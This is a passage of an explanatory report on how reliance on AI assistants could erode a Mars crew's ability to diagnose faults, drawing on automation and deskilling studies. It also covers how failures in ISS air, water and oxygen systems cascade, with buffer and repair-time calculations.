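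*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft remained strong, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble following their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising failed instruments. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". According to a press release that Shannon (2014) reposted, problems were more likely among pilots who relied more on the computers and let their thoughts drift.

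Casner and colleagues tested each pilot at only one point in a career, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. Weaker pilots might also rely more on the computers, which would produce the same association. But research on pilots in the 1970s had found a similar pattern after breaks from flying. Control skills lasted longer than calculation, spatial awareness and the ability to carry out procedures from memory.

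Diagnosing a life-support fault depends much more on keeping track of the system's state than on manual skill. If carbon dioxide is rising, the cause could be a stuck valve, a slow fan, a saturated filter, a faulty sensor or two people exercising. To tell these apart, an astronaut has to know which valves were open ten minutes ago, what the airflow should be, and which reading should change next if a guess is right. Software would normally track and display this information. An astronaut who had relied on the display for a year might still be able to replace a valve skilfully but misjudge which one needed replacing.

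Checking a procedure takes the same kind of thinking. *Risk of Inadequate Human-System Integration Architecture* (Gore, Vera and colleagues, 2021) describes the risk to distant crews partly as a failure to detect safety-critical errors in procedures, which would include those written by onboard AI. Unlike the pilots, a life-support crew would often have time to stop and look things up.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

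Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They compared systems by their degree of automation, which rises as a machine takes over more of the work of collecting information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. With more automation, people did better at routine work and tended to find it less demanding. When the automation failed, people who had more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well. This harm was most likely once the machine moved from interpreting information to choosing the action.

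For a carbon dioxide alarm, that boundary lies between software that reports a probable stuck valve and software that tells the crew to switch scrubbers. NASA has asked companies for software that would do both and also write the procedure.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same trade-off in a realistic simulation of plant operation and did not find it. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they questioned whether results from simpler laboratory tasks apply to complex work. Several researchers behind the meta-analysis replied that the experiment was not a proper test. They objected to the type of automation it used and how it measured operators' awareness, noted that it did not measure routine performance, and suspected that it had too little statistical power to find the effect. They also argued that the operators' own ratings gave some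 support for the trade-off.

The reply weakens the null result but does not turn it into evidence for the trade-off. A Mars crew would resemble plant operators more than students in a laboratory, and their long training, colleagues and other instruments could soften the effect of a failure. The trade-off is plausible for astronauts, but nobody knows how large it would be. The meta-analysis also mostly covers short experiments, so it shows how automation affects attention and understanding better than how skills change over a long voyage.

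### Doctors, programmers and students who work with AI

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken experts' skills comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the video, but used it for only some patients. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 percent among the 648 patients they examined without the AI.

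The comparison was observational and included no group of doctors who never received the AI. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382 once those using AI are included, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Even with the AI switched on, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, below their unaided rate before it arrived. If the AI helped at all, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed, and that lost skill doesn't explain the whole fall. If reliance on the AI did cause part of it, three months of use might have changed where the doctors looked more than what they knew.

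*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) gives stronger evidence of cause, but about learning skills rather than losing them. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz taken straight afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. AI users who asked for explanations scored better than those who simply handed over the work, but they chose how to use the AI, so they may have been keener to learn in the first place.

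In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues reported a larger trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on mathematics practice than students without one, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without AI. Another group used a chatbot that gave hints, prepared with teachers' help, instead of answers. They did 127 percent better in practice than students without AI, and about as well on the exam. In *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024), Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting found that AI had no overall effect on learning in two laboratory experiments. Their further analysis suggested that students understood less of each topic when they had the AI do exercises for them, and more when they asked it for explanations.

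AI does not always harm learning. The harm seems to depend on whether learners still have to think through the problem themselves. Astronauts who spent the years before a Mars mission training with an assistant that always named the fault could pass every exercise and still leave Earth unable to find a fault on their own. But none of these trials followed experts for close to 32 months or involved spacecraft.

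### Testing an assistant on spacecraft faults

The most relevant experiments on spacecraft faults used Daphne-AT, a virtual assistant from Texas A&M University. It monitors life-support measurements, such as oxygen, carbon dioxide and trace contaminants, and alerts the crew if one leaves its normal range. It then suggests possible causes and shows a procedure. It combines fixed logic with methods that learn from data, and it gives advice but does not take actions itself, as an AI agent would.

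*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes a test with 12 people who had science or engineering backgrounds and an average age of about 25. In a virtual model of a NASA habitat, each person tried to resolve five urgent life-support faults with the assistant and five without it. One fault was a breakdown of the equipment that removes carbon dioxide.

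| Average result | With Daphne-AT | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Faults resolved, out of five | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Mental workload score | 45.5 | 66.0 |
| Situation awareness score | 5.19 | 4.41 |

The differences in faults resolved and workload were statistically significant, and the difference in situation awareness narrowly missed significance. *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2025), the later journal article, reports that people also worked faster with Daphne-AT. Their total situation awareness did not change significantly, but their scores for understanding improved. More than 70 percent of participants considered Daphne-AT reliable and trustworthy.

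The participants resolved 82 percent of faults with the assistant and 54 percent without it. At those rates, a crew that always used the assistant and lost all ability to cope alone would still resolve more faults in total than a crew with no assistant, as long as it was working for at least two-thirds of them (0.66 × 82 is about 54). But the average is a poor measure of safety in life support, where one unresolved fault can be fatal. A power failure, for instance, might stop the air equipment and the assistant together.

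The benefit was also smaller for experienced people. NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA) is a habitat in Houston where crews of four live in isolation for 45 days. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022) describes giving HERA crews six faults to handle individually and six as a group, half of them with the assistant Daphne-AT. The participants included engineers and pilots, and Daphne-AT made no significant difference to how long they took, according to Texas A&M Engineering. Daniel Selva, who leads the project, thought this was partly because they had more training and experience than the students in the laboratory.

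Trained astronauts might depend on an assistant less than students do, in which case losing it would hurt them less. But they might also have done well because their training was recent and the test was limited. Selva pointed out that the team could present only a certain number of different faults, and the HERA crews had more chances to practise them. The same people could perform more like the students if they faced a fault they had never seen two years into a voyage.

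*Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) compared trust in the laboratory and in HERA. On a standard questionnaire, the 12 people in the laboratory averaged 30.7, while the 16 in HERA averaged 26.0 when working alone and 30.6 when working as a group. The experienced crew members may have been a little warier when alone, but the 4.7-point gap between them and the laboratory group is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 4.1, so it could easily be chance.

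### What happens when the advice is wrong or missing

The HERA study could have tested for skill loss, because the crews handled half the faults without help. The reported results compare aided with unaided work, but they don't show whether unaided work got better or worse over the 45 days. In the laboratory, each person had one session of each kind, which is far too little time for a skill to fade.

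Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing bad advice in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*. They divided 30 people into three groups, each using a version of Daphne with high, medium or low accuracy. Accuracy affected how well people diagnosed faults, how hard they found the work and how confident they felt, but it had no significant effect on how much they trusted the assistant.

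That combination is worrying because a crew protects itself from a poor adviser by trusting it less. There are milder explanations. Each person saw only one level of accuracy, so nobody could compare a good version with a bad one, and with only about ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in trust. Total scores also do not show how often people accepted a particular wrong diagnosis.

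Two older laboratory studies tested this more directly, using AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, with an automated aid for finding faults. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) recorded which readings 24 participants looked at before accepting a diagnosis. Participants often checked too little to verify the diagnosis, and those who checked least were the most likely to follow a false one. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), people who had used the most automated version of the aid had trouble returning to manual work when it was taken away. Some participants given false advice had looked at the readings that contradicted it but discounted them or did not take them in. Neither aid was modern AI, and the participants had trained for hours rather than years, but the task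 was close to what a Mars crew would have to do.

### The AMADEE-24 simulation and other crew trials

AMADEE-24, a simulated Mars mission run by the Austrian Space Forum in Armenia in 2024, tested a chatbot alongside delayed help from mission control. In one experiment, the analog astronauts maintained and repaired a simulated photobioreactor, a device in which photosynthetic organisms turn carbon dioxide into oxygen. *Staying Alive* (Bhatia, Schirm and colleagues, 2024) describes four conditions: no support, an AI chatbot, a support centre with a 10-minute communication delay, and both the chatbot and the support centre. In every condition, the crew also had written procedures on a screen.

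That comparison makes sense for a Mars ship because it compares AI with the help that would really be available. The crew completed 18 runs, according to the Austrian Space Forum's *A-24 Mission Report 2.0* (2024). With four conditions, that is only four or five runs of each. The published accounts give no scores for performance, workload or trust. According to the report, the crew would have preferred to speak to the chatbot instead of typing, and training in how to question it would have got them more helpful answers. The crew also had frequent questions about the photobioreactor's own screen, which the designers had thought obvious. Neither account describes giving the crew false advice or retesting them after taking the chatbot away.

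In *Human-AI Interaction in Space*, Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu (2025) had seven analog astronauts use a language-model assistant in four sessions, three of them at a Mars research station in the Utah desert. In one task, participants asked the assistant how to purify water after a breakdown. They rated their experience of using it, but these ratings do not show whether they could have purified the water.

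In July 2025 a space station crew member used a chat assistant while commanding four robots on the ground. *NealAI* (Knestel, Mayershofer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the astronaut tried to test the assistant with arithmetic questions, but a filter meant to keep it on mission topics blocked the answers. Astronauts will want to find out where an assistant goes wrong before they depend on it, and a filter like this makes that harder.

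In *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight*, Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson interviewed three astronauts and 12 spaceflight experts. One engineer said that things in space operations have to work "ten times out of ten". No assistant can guarantee that for faults its designers didn't foresee, and one that came close could make its users worse at catching the remaining errors. If an assistant is wrong in 10 percent of cases and the crew catches half of those errors, they act on bad advice 5 percent of the time. If better software is wrong in only 2 percent of cases, but the crew rarely checks it and catches only a tenth of the errors, the figure is 1.8 percent. The crew is safer than before, but the figure would be 1 percent if they still caught half the errors.

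### Explanations and confidence displays

One possible remedy is for the assistant to explain its reasons. In the 2025 experiment with different levels of accuracy, people performed better and had higher situation awareness when Daphne explained its recommendations. They also trusted it more and felt more confident. That helps when the assistant is accurate, but more trust in an inaccurate one could lead a crew to accept its mistakes.

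The form of an explanation seems to matter, and research on this is usually called *explainable AI*. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared several forms in a large experiment with people working alongside software agents. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for the answer to change, did well, while confidence scores did less well. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, found some benefit from numbers. People diagnosed simulated spacecraft faults less well when Daphne's diagnosis was uncertain, but numerical likelihoods with detailed justifications helped them more than likelihoods in words, especially in the uncertain cases. The two results may not conflict, because Dutta and colleagues introduced the numbers and justifications together, and most of the benefit may have come from the justifications.

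A counterfactual explanation could be useful in life support because it gives the crew something to check, which an explanation that only sounds reasonable does not. If the assistant diagnoses a stuck valve and adds that it would have diagnosed a fan fault had the airflow been below a certain value, an astronaut can measure the airflow. The astronaut still needs to know what airflow is and where to measure it, so even a good explanation cannot replace the knowledge that relying on the assistant may erode.

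Confidence displays have a further weakness on a new ship. Suppose the crew double-checks any diagnosis that the assistant rates below 80 percent confidence. This works if wrong diagnoses usually get low ratings. But if the assistant gives 95 percent to a wrong diagnosis of a fault that nobody foresaw, the crew would skip the check when they most need it. Before launch, engineers could compare the stated confidence with actual results on thousands of simulated faults, but only for the kinds of fault they had thought to simulate.

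### Practice without the assistant

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. Bainbridge also argued that the most successful automation may need the most investment in training, because it leaves people the least to do. Casner's results suggest that this practice should focus on thinking. Opening valves manually on a screen would do little good if the software still showed the astronaut which one to open.

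A ship will probably have many small faults that can wait hours or days for a repair. Each week, two astronauts could diagnose one of these, or a recorded fault if there were no new ones, before looking at the assistant's answer. At half an hour per session, this would take about 140 working hours over 32 months, or 35 for each of the four astronauts. The sessions would also show them how often the assistant was wrong. If it misdiagnosed 5 percent of the cases, they would see about seven mistakes during the mission.

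Bahner and colleagues let some participants experience failures of the fault-finding aid during training, and those participants later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, which suggests that seeing mistakes helps. Practice without the aid might not have that effect on its own, since a skilled person can still accept bad advice without checking it. Crews would therefore need both kinds of exercise, some without an assistant and some in which instructors make it give wrong advice. Instructors would have to keep the false advice from affecting real equipment, and they should probably limit it so that crews do not start rejecting good advice.

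Nobody has tested whether a routine like this preserves astronauts' ability to diagnose faults. The school trial supports giving hints rather than answers to people who are still learning, which is a different problem from keeping a skill. NASA could have some analog crews use an assistant for every fault and others work without it once a week, then test both groups with the assistant switched off and with it giving wrong advice. Simulated missions of 45 days are probably too short for much skill to fade. Year-long missions would be better, but each has only four people, so a clear answer would take several missions.

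## How a fault spreads through air, water, power and cooling

Life-support machines supply each other, so a fault in one can stop another that has nothing wrong with it. On the International Space Station, for example, clean water feeds the oxygen generator, and the cabin air conditioner feeds the carbon dioxide scrubber. How far a cascading failure spreads depends largely on the buffers between the machines, which are reserves of air, water, heat capacity or energy that give the crew time to act.

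### From urine to oxygen

*Unveiling the System-of-Systems Complexity in Regenerative ECLSS* (Chen, Reuland and colleagues, 2025) traces the water loop through the American half of the station. The toilet sends chemically treated urine to a urine processor, which distils it at low pressure and leaves a brine. A brine processor blows warm air past a bag whose membrane lets water vapour out but keeps the brine in. The vapour mixes with moisture from the crew's breath and sweat in the cabin air, and the air conditioners condense both. The water processor then filters the condensate and the distilled urine, breaks down the remaining organic chemicals in a hot reactor, and adds iodine to stop microbes growing.

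Some of the clean water goes to the oxygen generator, which uses electricity to split it:

2 H₂O → 2 H₂ + O₂

The oxygen goes into the cabin. Until 2017 the station could combine the leftover hydrogen with carbon dioxide from the scrubber in a Sabatier reactor, which makes methane and water:

CO₂ + 4 H₂ → CH₄ + 2 H₂O

The water went back to the water processor and the methane went overboard.

NASA has demonstrated that the station's equipment can recover 98 percent of the crew's water. In *NASA just recycled 98% of all astronaut pee and sweat*, Christopher Brown, who works on the station's life support, explained that a crew that set out with 100 pounds of water would lose two pounds and keep reusing the rest. An average litre would pass through the loop 50 times before it was lost, compared with ten times at 90 percent recovery. The brine processor, which made it possible to recover the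 last few percent, began as a one-year demonstration and had been running for three years when *Brine Processor Assembly 2023-24* described its performance.

The station recovers much less from carbon dioxide. Ridley, Brown and colleagues (2024) report in *International Space Station as a Testbed for Exploration Environmental Control* that the Sabatier reactor has been out of use since October 2017, and that NASA planned to deliver an upgraded one in early 2026. Even a working reactor would recover only part of what is lost, because it runs short of hydrogen. Takada, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Status of the Advanced Oxygen Generation Assembly*, put a person's oxygen use at 0.85 kg a day, or 3.4 kg for a crew of four. Making that much oxygen takes 3.8 kg of water and yields 0.43 kg of hydrogen. The reactor could turn that hydrogen and 2.3 kg of carbon dioxide, a little over half of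 what four people breathe out, into 1.9 kg of water, which is half the amount used to make the oxygen. Half of the hydrogen would leave the ship in methane.

### What each machine needs

Life support machines depend on one another for water and gas. Each machine also needs power, and nearly all of them need cooling.

| Machine | What it takes from the loop | What else it needs besides power |
|---|---|---|
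| Cabin air conditioner | Humid air | Cold water from the cooling system, a fan, a water separator |
| Urine processor | Treated urine | Coolant, a controller |
| Brine processor | Brine | Warm airflow, and an air conditioner to collect the vapour |
| Water processor | Condensate and distilled urine | Cooling, a little oxygen |
| Oxygen generator | Clean water | Cooling, nitrogen for flushing, a vent to space |
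| Carbon dioxide scrubber | Cool, dry air from the air conditioner | Air cooling for its rack, a vent to space or a Sabatier reactor |
| Sabatier reactor | Hydrogen and carbon dioxide | High temperature, a vent for methane |

Chen and colleagues also chart the direct links among 16 kinds of life-support equipment, including tanks and smoke detectors. They mark 38 links, nearly a third of the 120 possible pairs.

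The water processor needs oxygen and the oxygen generator needs water, so after a long shutdown each could be unable to start without the other. The station avoids this by supplying the water processor with oxygen from storage tanks, so it can start even if the generator is off.

Ventilation matters more on the station than on Earth. Warm air does not rise in weightlessness, so exhaled carbon dioxide can collect around a person's head unless a fan moves it. The station also keeps its main air and water equipment in two modules, so ducts and fans carry air there from the others. They can circulate all the air on the station in two to three hours, according to NASA's book on the station. If the fans to a distant module stopped, its air would get worse even if the carbon dioxide scrubber was still working.

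Every machine also relies on sensors and computers, which is why the computer failure of 2007 stopped the Russian atmosphere control equipment. Some of this dependence is hard to see. The station's gas analyser calculates the amount of oxygen from its own measurement of the air's composition and a cabin pressure reading from another device. If the pressure reading were 5 percent too high, the oxygen figure would be too, and a program that relied on it might add too little oxygen. Ground controllers usually control the oxygen supply on the station, but on a Mars ship it would be an obvious job to give to software.

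### When the water processor stops

Suppose a Mars ship has tanks the size of the station's, with room for 45 litres of wastewater and 56 litres of clean water. Assume that its crew of four uses 10 litres of water a day for food and drink and that 12 litres a day of condensate and distilled urine flow to the water processor. (Urine alone would come to about 6 litres, going by NASA's figure of 9 kg a day for six people.) The oxygen generator takes another 3.8 litres of clean water. A failed pump would then spread its effects as follows:

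1. The water processor stops. The crew still has clean water, and nothing else has changed.
2. Wastewater collects in its tank, which fills in less than four days even if it was empty at the start.
3. The urine processor has nowhere to send its distilled water and has to stop too. The air conditioners must keep running to cool the cabin, so the crew has to drain their condensate into another tank or into bags.
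4. Meanwhile the crew and the oxygen generator empty the clean-water tank in about four days.
5. If the crew switches off the oxygen generator to save drinking water, the Sabatier reactor loses its hydrogen and stops making water.
6. The oxygen in the cabin starts to fall, several days after a pump failed in a different machine.

The station's flexible water bags, which hold about 43 litres each, can interrupt this sequence in two places. An empty bag can store three and a half days of wastewater, and a full one extends the clean supply by three days. Afterwards, the station's water processor, which can treat about 13 litres an hour, would clear a week's backlog in less than seven hours.

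The water supply needs constant management even when nothing has broken. People drink and sweat different amounts, and NASA's forecasts of how much water will be in each tank are not accurate more than three days ahead. Controllers adjust the balance by, for example, running the cooling water colder so that more moisture condenses out of the air. An AI agent in charge of the water supply could do the same, but this would also change the humidity and the load on the cooling system. If separate agents ran the air and the cooling, each might treat the other's adjustment as a fault. That is an extrapolation, but NASA engineers have already seen the need for coordination. Badger, Higbee and colleagues (2018), in *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission*, call for an onboard manager that can assess the state of the whole vehicle and plan a response across it.

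### When the scrubber loses its air supply

The scrubber in the station's Node 3 module works on cool, dry air from that module's air conditioner. Drying the air matters because the material that traps carbon dioxide works better without moisture. If the air conditioner fails, the scrubber has to go off as well, because it has no other direct source of airflow, as Chen and colleagues explain. On a ship with only one of each machine, the fault would continue:

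1. The air conditioner's fan fails, and the crew or the software shuts down the scrubber.
2. Carbon dioxide begins to build up at once, because the crew keeps breathing it out.
3. The Sabatier reactor, if there is one, runs out of carbon dioxide. It stops returning water, and the oxygen generator's hydrogen goes overboard.
4. Moisture from breath and from the brine processor stays in the air, so less water reaches the water processor.
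5. The rising carbon dioxide gives the crew headaches and may slow their thinking while they are looking for the fault.

The last step makes this sequence worse than the one in the water system, because being short of clean water for a day does not impair a crew's ability to read a wiring diagram.

On the station, a fault usually stops spreading at the first step. The Destiny laboratory module has its own scrubber and two air conditioners, and controllers can switch the scrubber from one air conditioner to the other by moving a valve. If both scrubbers stopped working, the crew could load canisters of lithium hydroxide, a chemical that absorbs carbon dioxide, into a fan unit.

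The same two machines can also affect each other much more slowly. A worn heat exchanger in an air conditioner lets droplets of water into the duct. If enough water reaches the scrubber, it shortens the life of the bed that dries the air. A crew might then replace the bed without realising that the water would ruin the new one too. The air conditioner's sensors give a warning by detecting water more often and for longer as the heat exchanger wears out. An AI system that compared months of data from both machines might trace the problem to the heat exchanger sooner than a busy crew would.

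### How long the crew has

The time available depends on how fast the air changes. For a gas that people add to the cabin or use up at a steady rate, the ideal gas law gives:

pressure change per day = nRT / V

Here n is the number of moles added or used per day, R is the gas constant (8.314), T is the temperature in kelvin and V is the volume of the cabin in cubic metres. Four people might produce about 4.2 kg of carbon dioxide a day, or 95.4 moles. In a 100-cubic-metre cabin at 295 K (22 °C), the calculation is:

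95.4 × 8.314 × 295 / 100 ≈ 2,340 pascals

That is 2.3 kilopascals, or 17.6 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), the unit NASA uses for cabin air. The 4.2 kg is an assumption, but it fits the oxygen rate Takada and colleagues use. With these two figures, people breathe out about nine molecules of carbon dioxide for every ten of oxygen they consume, which is normal for humans.

NASA keeps the station's carbon dioxide below 4 mmHg, typically around 3.5. Some astronauts have reported headaches above 4. Above 20 mmHg, people may also breathe faster and perform worse, and their central nervous system may slow down. Oxygen changes at a similar speed, falling by 19.5 mmHg a day for this crew, but a normal cabin starts with about 159 mmHg. In an emergency, NASA allows oxygen to drop to about 110 mmHg, equivalent to an altitude of 3,048 metres, for up to a day.

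| What has stopped | Change | Time for four people in 100 m³ |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide removal | From 3.5 to 4 mmHg | About 40 minutes |
| Carbon dioxide removal | From 3.5 to 20 mmHg | About 23 hours |
| Oxygen supply | From 159 to 110 mmHg | About 2.5 days |
| Water processing | 56 litres of clean water to none | About 4 days, or 5.6 with the oxygen generator off |

In a sealed cabin, people suffer from their own carbon dioxide well before they run short of oxygen. Doubling the volume would double the times for both gases and leave the time for water unchanged. Closing hatches reduces the available volume and so shortens the times for both gases. If the four crew members had to retreat into a 25-cubic-metre section with no scrubber, carbon dioxide would reach 20 mmHg in less than six hours.

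These figures assume that fans mix the air evenly. NASA compares the station's sleeping compartments to phone booths. If a 2-cubic-metre compartment were completely sealed, one person breathing out carbon dioxide at the average daily rate would add about 9 mmHg an hour, although a sleeper would produce less. The station's compartments have redundant fans and an alarm for this reason.

### What has failed on the station

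The station's life-support equipment breaks down regularly, but so far the backups have contained the faults. The four cases in the table show how much repair times vary.

| Date | Equipment | Cause | Time to repair | What covered the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter of 2015–16 | Node 3 scrubber | Failed motor controller | About 13 hours of crew work | Replacement part |
| October 2017 | Sabatier reactor | Reactor failure | More than eight years, under the 2024 plan | Water supplies, with the gases vented |
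| October 2022 | Experimental amine scrubber | Failed controller card | About 15 months | Other scrubbers |
| September 2024 | American oxygen generator | Worn membrane in one cell | Three days | On-board spare |

Spaceflight101's *Maintenance Work on Tap for Space Station Crew* reports the 2015–16 repair by Scott Kelly and Tim Kopra. The oxygen generator also stopped that week because a hydrogen sensor had failed. The article does not connect the two faults, and they may well have been a coincidence. Whether they were connected would hardly matter to a crew of four, since the same people would have to make both repairs.

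Small electronic and mechanical parts cause much of the trouble in life support. *ISS ECLS System Overview of Events 2023*, slides by Robinson, Balistreri and colleagues (2024), covers a blower failure on the station's older type of scrubber and events involving its heater controller, motor controller and valves. A ship can carry spares for parts like these if someone has predicted which ones it will need.

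The oxygen generator has the best-documented history. *On Orbit ISS Oxygen Generation System Operation Status* reports that it ran only intermittently in 2009 and 2010 because filters clogged and acid built up in its water. On 5 July 2010 it shut down when the voltage across its cells rose too high, and the crew fitted the spare on board (*Investigation into the High Voltage Shutdown of the Oxygen Generator System*). A bed installed in May 2011 to remove the acid allowed the generator to run continuously. The operation status paper also mentions a power failure that may have caused water to condense on a hydrogen sensor inside the generator.

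In August 2024 engineers on the ground saw the voltage of one cell in the oxygen generator start to fall. By 16 September it had dropped to 1.42 volts. The generator would not have shut itself down until 1.0 volt, but the engineers feared that a hot spot would burn a hole in the membrane that keeps hydrogen and oxygen apart. A fire there could have damaged neighbouring parts. Controllers switched the generator off even though twelve people were aboard, slightly more than it could support at full output. The crew flushed the pipes the next day and installed the spare on 18 September. After one failed start, the generator was working again on 19 September.

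A three-day repair might be too long for a Mars crew, because oxygen in the 100-cubic-metre cabin would fall to NASA's emergency level after two and a half days. About 10 kg of stored oxygen would supply four people for the whole repair, but only if it is on board and its valves work without the generator.

Spares can bring their own faults. The generator failed to start four times in 2024. Takada and colleagues traced this to a faulty pressure regulator combined with gas in a filter bed. Manufacturers ship the bed with a nitrogen bubble to allow for expansion, and the bubble takes about six months to work its way out. While it remained, it helped push extra water into the part that separates hydrogen from water, and the generator shut itself down. Several of the generator's pumps had jammed earlier because a coating on their connectors left deposits on the gears. In 2025 the pump in use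 and one of the spares on board still had the suspect connectors, though another spare had new ones.

In September 2006 the older Russian oxygen generator, Elektron, overheated and leaked potassium hydroxide, a mildly toxic liquid, causing a brief emergency. *Space Station Crew Repairs Main Oxygen Generator* describes the next crew's repair. The American generator did not start working until July 2007, so the station had no second machine of this kind to take over.

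Ridley and colleagues describe a coolant leak outside the station shortly before several planned spacewalks. Spacewalkers could have brought the coolant, a silicon compound called a siloxane, inside on their suits. From the cabin air it could have damaged the coating that helps the air conditioners collect water, then passed into the condensate and made it harder for the water processor to produce clean water. NASA planned to isolate the suits and put extra charcoal filters over the main air conditioner's intake. A diagram of pipes and cables would not have shown this route, because it ran through a spacesuit and the open air of the cabin. Software that predicts how a fault will spread would also miss it if it relied only on the diagram.

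### What closing the loop saves and what it costs

A Mars crew needs recycling because it saves so much weight. Four people who together produce 12 litres of wastewater a day would produce 11.7 tonnes over 32 months. The crew would have to replace about 1.2 tonnes of that with 90 percent recovery, or about 230 kg with 98 percent. Absorbing all their carbon dioxide with lithium hydroxide would take at least 4.4 tonnes of the chemical. Takada and colleagues state that a system without recycling would not be practical for a mission of several years.

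The harder decision is how far to close the loop. A working Sabatier reactor would save 1.9 kg of water a day for this crew, or nearly 1.9 tonnes over 32 months. If the reactor, its spares and its share of the power and cooling equipment weighed 500 kg (an invented figure), it would have to run for about 260 days before it saved any weight overall. The station's reactor arrived in 2010 and failed after seven years, which would be long enough for this mission. But a reactor reduces the launch weight only if designers trust it enough to leave behind the water it is supposed to save. If they pack that water too, the ship will be heavier than it would be without the reactor.

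Brown and Smith, in *Integrated ECLSS Ground Testbed Development and Status for 2025*, note that a ship has to carry more spares when its life-support equipment is less reliable. They rank the combination of reliability and weight among the largest risks of flying people beyond Earth orbit. Each additional recycling machine therefore needs to save more than its own weight.

There are also reasons other than weight to keep systems simple. Badger and colleagues studied a ship waiting empty in Mars orbit while its crew is on the surface. They recommend simpler designs and simpler connections between systems. Above all, they want designers to establish early which systems depend on each other. They also favor designs that lengthen the "time to criticality", the time from the first sign of a problem until it critically affects operations if nobody intervenes. Their reasoning should apply at least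 as strongly to a crewed ship, because many faults are more urgent with people aboard.

However, extra machines add different kinds of risk. If the brine processor or the Sabatier reactor stops, the ship uses up its water faster, but the crew has weeks to respond. If the only air conditioner stops, the crew loses its scrubber within the hour. A designer could therefore accept a fairly unreliable machine at the end of the chain but refuse to let two essential machines share one fan. The machine at the end must also be unable to harm the others, for example by sending contaminated water back to them. The others can harm it too, so NASA's redesign of the Sabatier reactor adds a filter to keep out contamination, and humidity sensors that put the reactor into a safe state if moisture arrives with the carbon dioxide.

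To close the loop further, NASA is developing a unit that would break down the reactor's methane and return the hydrogen, so the reactor could treat more carbon dioxide and save more water. But the new unit would depend on the reactor, which depends on both the scrubber and the oxygen generator. The unit might be worth adding to a ship that could survive without it, but it would be dangerous for designers to cut the water reserve because they expected all four machines to work.

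### Tanks, spares and separate equipment

A buffer works by letting one machine stop without immediately stopping the next. A 30-day reserve for a crew of four, calculated from the rates above, would weigh roughly:

| Reserve | Amount | What the crew still needs to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 102 kg, plus tanks | Valves and a pressure reading |
| Lithium hydroxide | At least 137 kg, plus canisters | A fan |
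| Water for food and drink | 300 kg, plus bags | A pump, or pressure on the bag |

The total is a little over half a tonne. That would give the crew a month to diagnose a fault, wait for advice from Earth, and rebuild a part, even if the whole loop stopped. It would not protect them from a loss of cooling, because they would still need fans to move the air, and the fans would give off heat.

The station has larger and more varied stores than this. It has oxygen tanks outside the airlock and another on its main truss, and cargo ships deliver more oxygen. It also carries solid "candles" that release oxygen when they burn. They don't need a working generator, but NASA keeps them for extreme emergencies because they are a fire risk.

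An oxygen reserve may be harder to refill than to use. The generator sends oxygen straight into the cabin at low pressure, and the station relies on cargo ships to top up its tanks. Unless a Mars ship carried a suitable compressor, each emergency would permanently reduce the oxygen left for the next one. The crew and any AI adviser would need to track the remaining supply, because a response that was sensible in the first year could be reckless by the third.

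Buffers also affect what to switch off in a power shortage. The station's scrubber uses about 1 kilowatt. Splitting enough water for four people takes at least 0.7 kilowatts, calculated from the minimum voltage that Takada and colleagues give for the cells. The cabin holds days of oxygen but becomes unpleasant within hours without a scrubber, so the oxygen generator should usually be switched off first. A program that shut down the biggest consumer would switch off the scrubber instead. But the failed starts of 2024 show that an oxygen generator may not restart when the crew wants it to, so even a short shutdown carries some risk.

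Separate equipment protects against faults that last longer than the stored supplies. Five air conditioners on the station can send condensate to the water system, and any one of them can supply enough. The American and Russian segments each have their own scrubber and oxygen generator. But two scrubbers that share a cooling loop would both stop if the loop failed, and smoke or siloxane in the cabin air would enter every machine that takes in that air.

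The station also relies on regular deliveries for spares. According to Chen and colleagues, it keeps one spare fan and one spare water separator for its air conditioners, and two spare fan units for the 35 places where racks need air cooling. It keeps no spare heat exchanger, because the part is large and wears out slowly enough for NASA to launch a replacement in time. If necessary, the crew could take one from the laboratory module, which has two air conditioners. A Mars ship would need to carry a spare heat exchanger or have a second air conditioner that it could do without.

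### Testing faults without risking a crew

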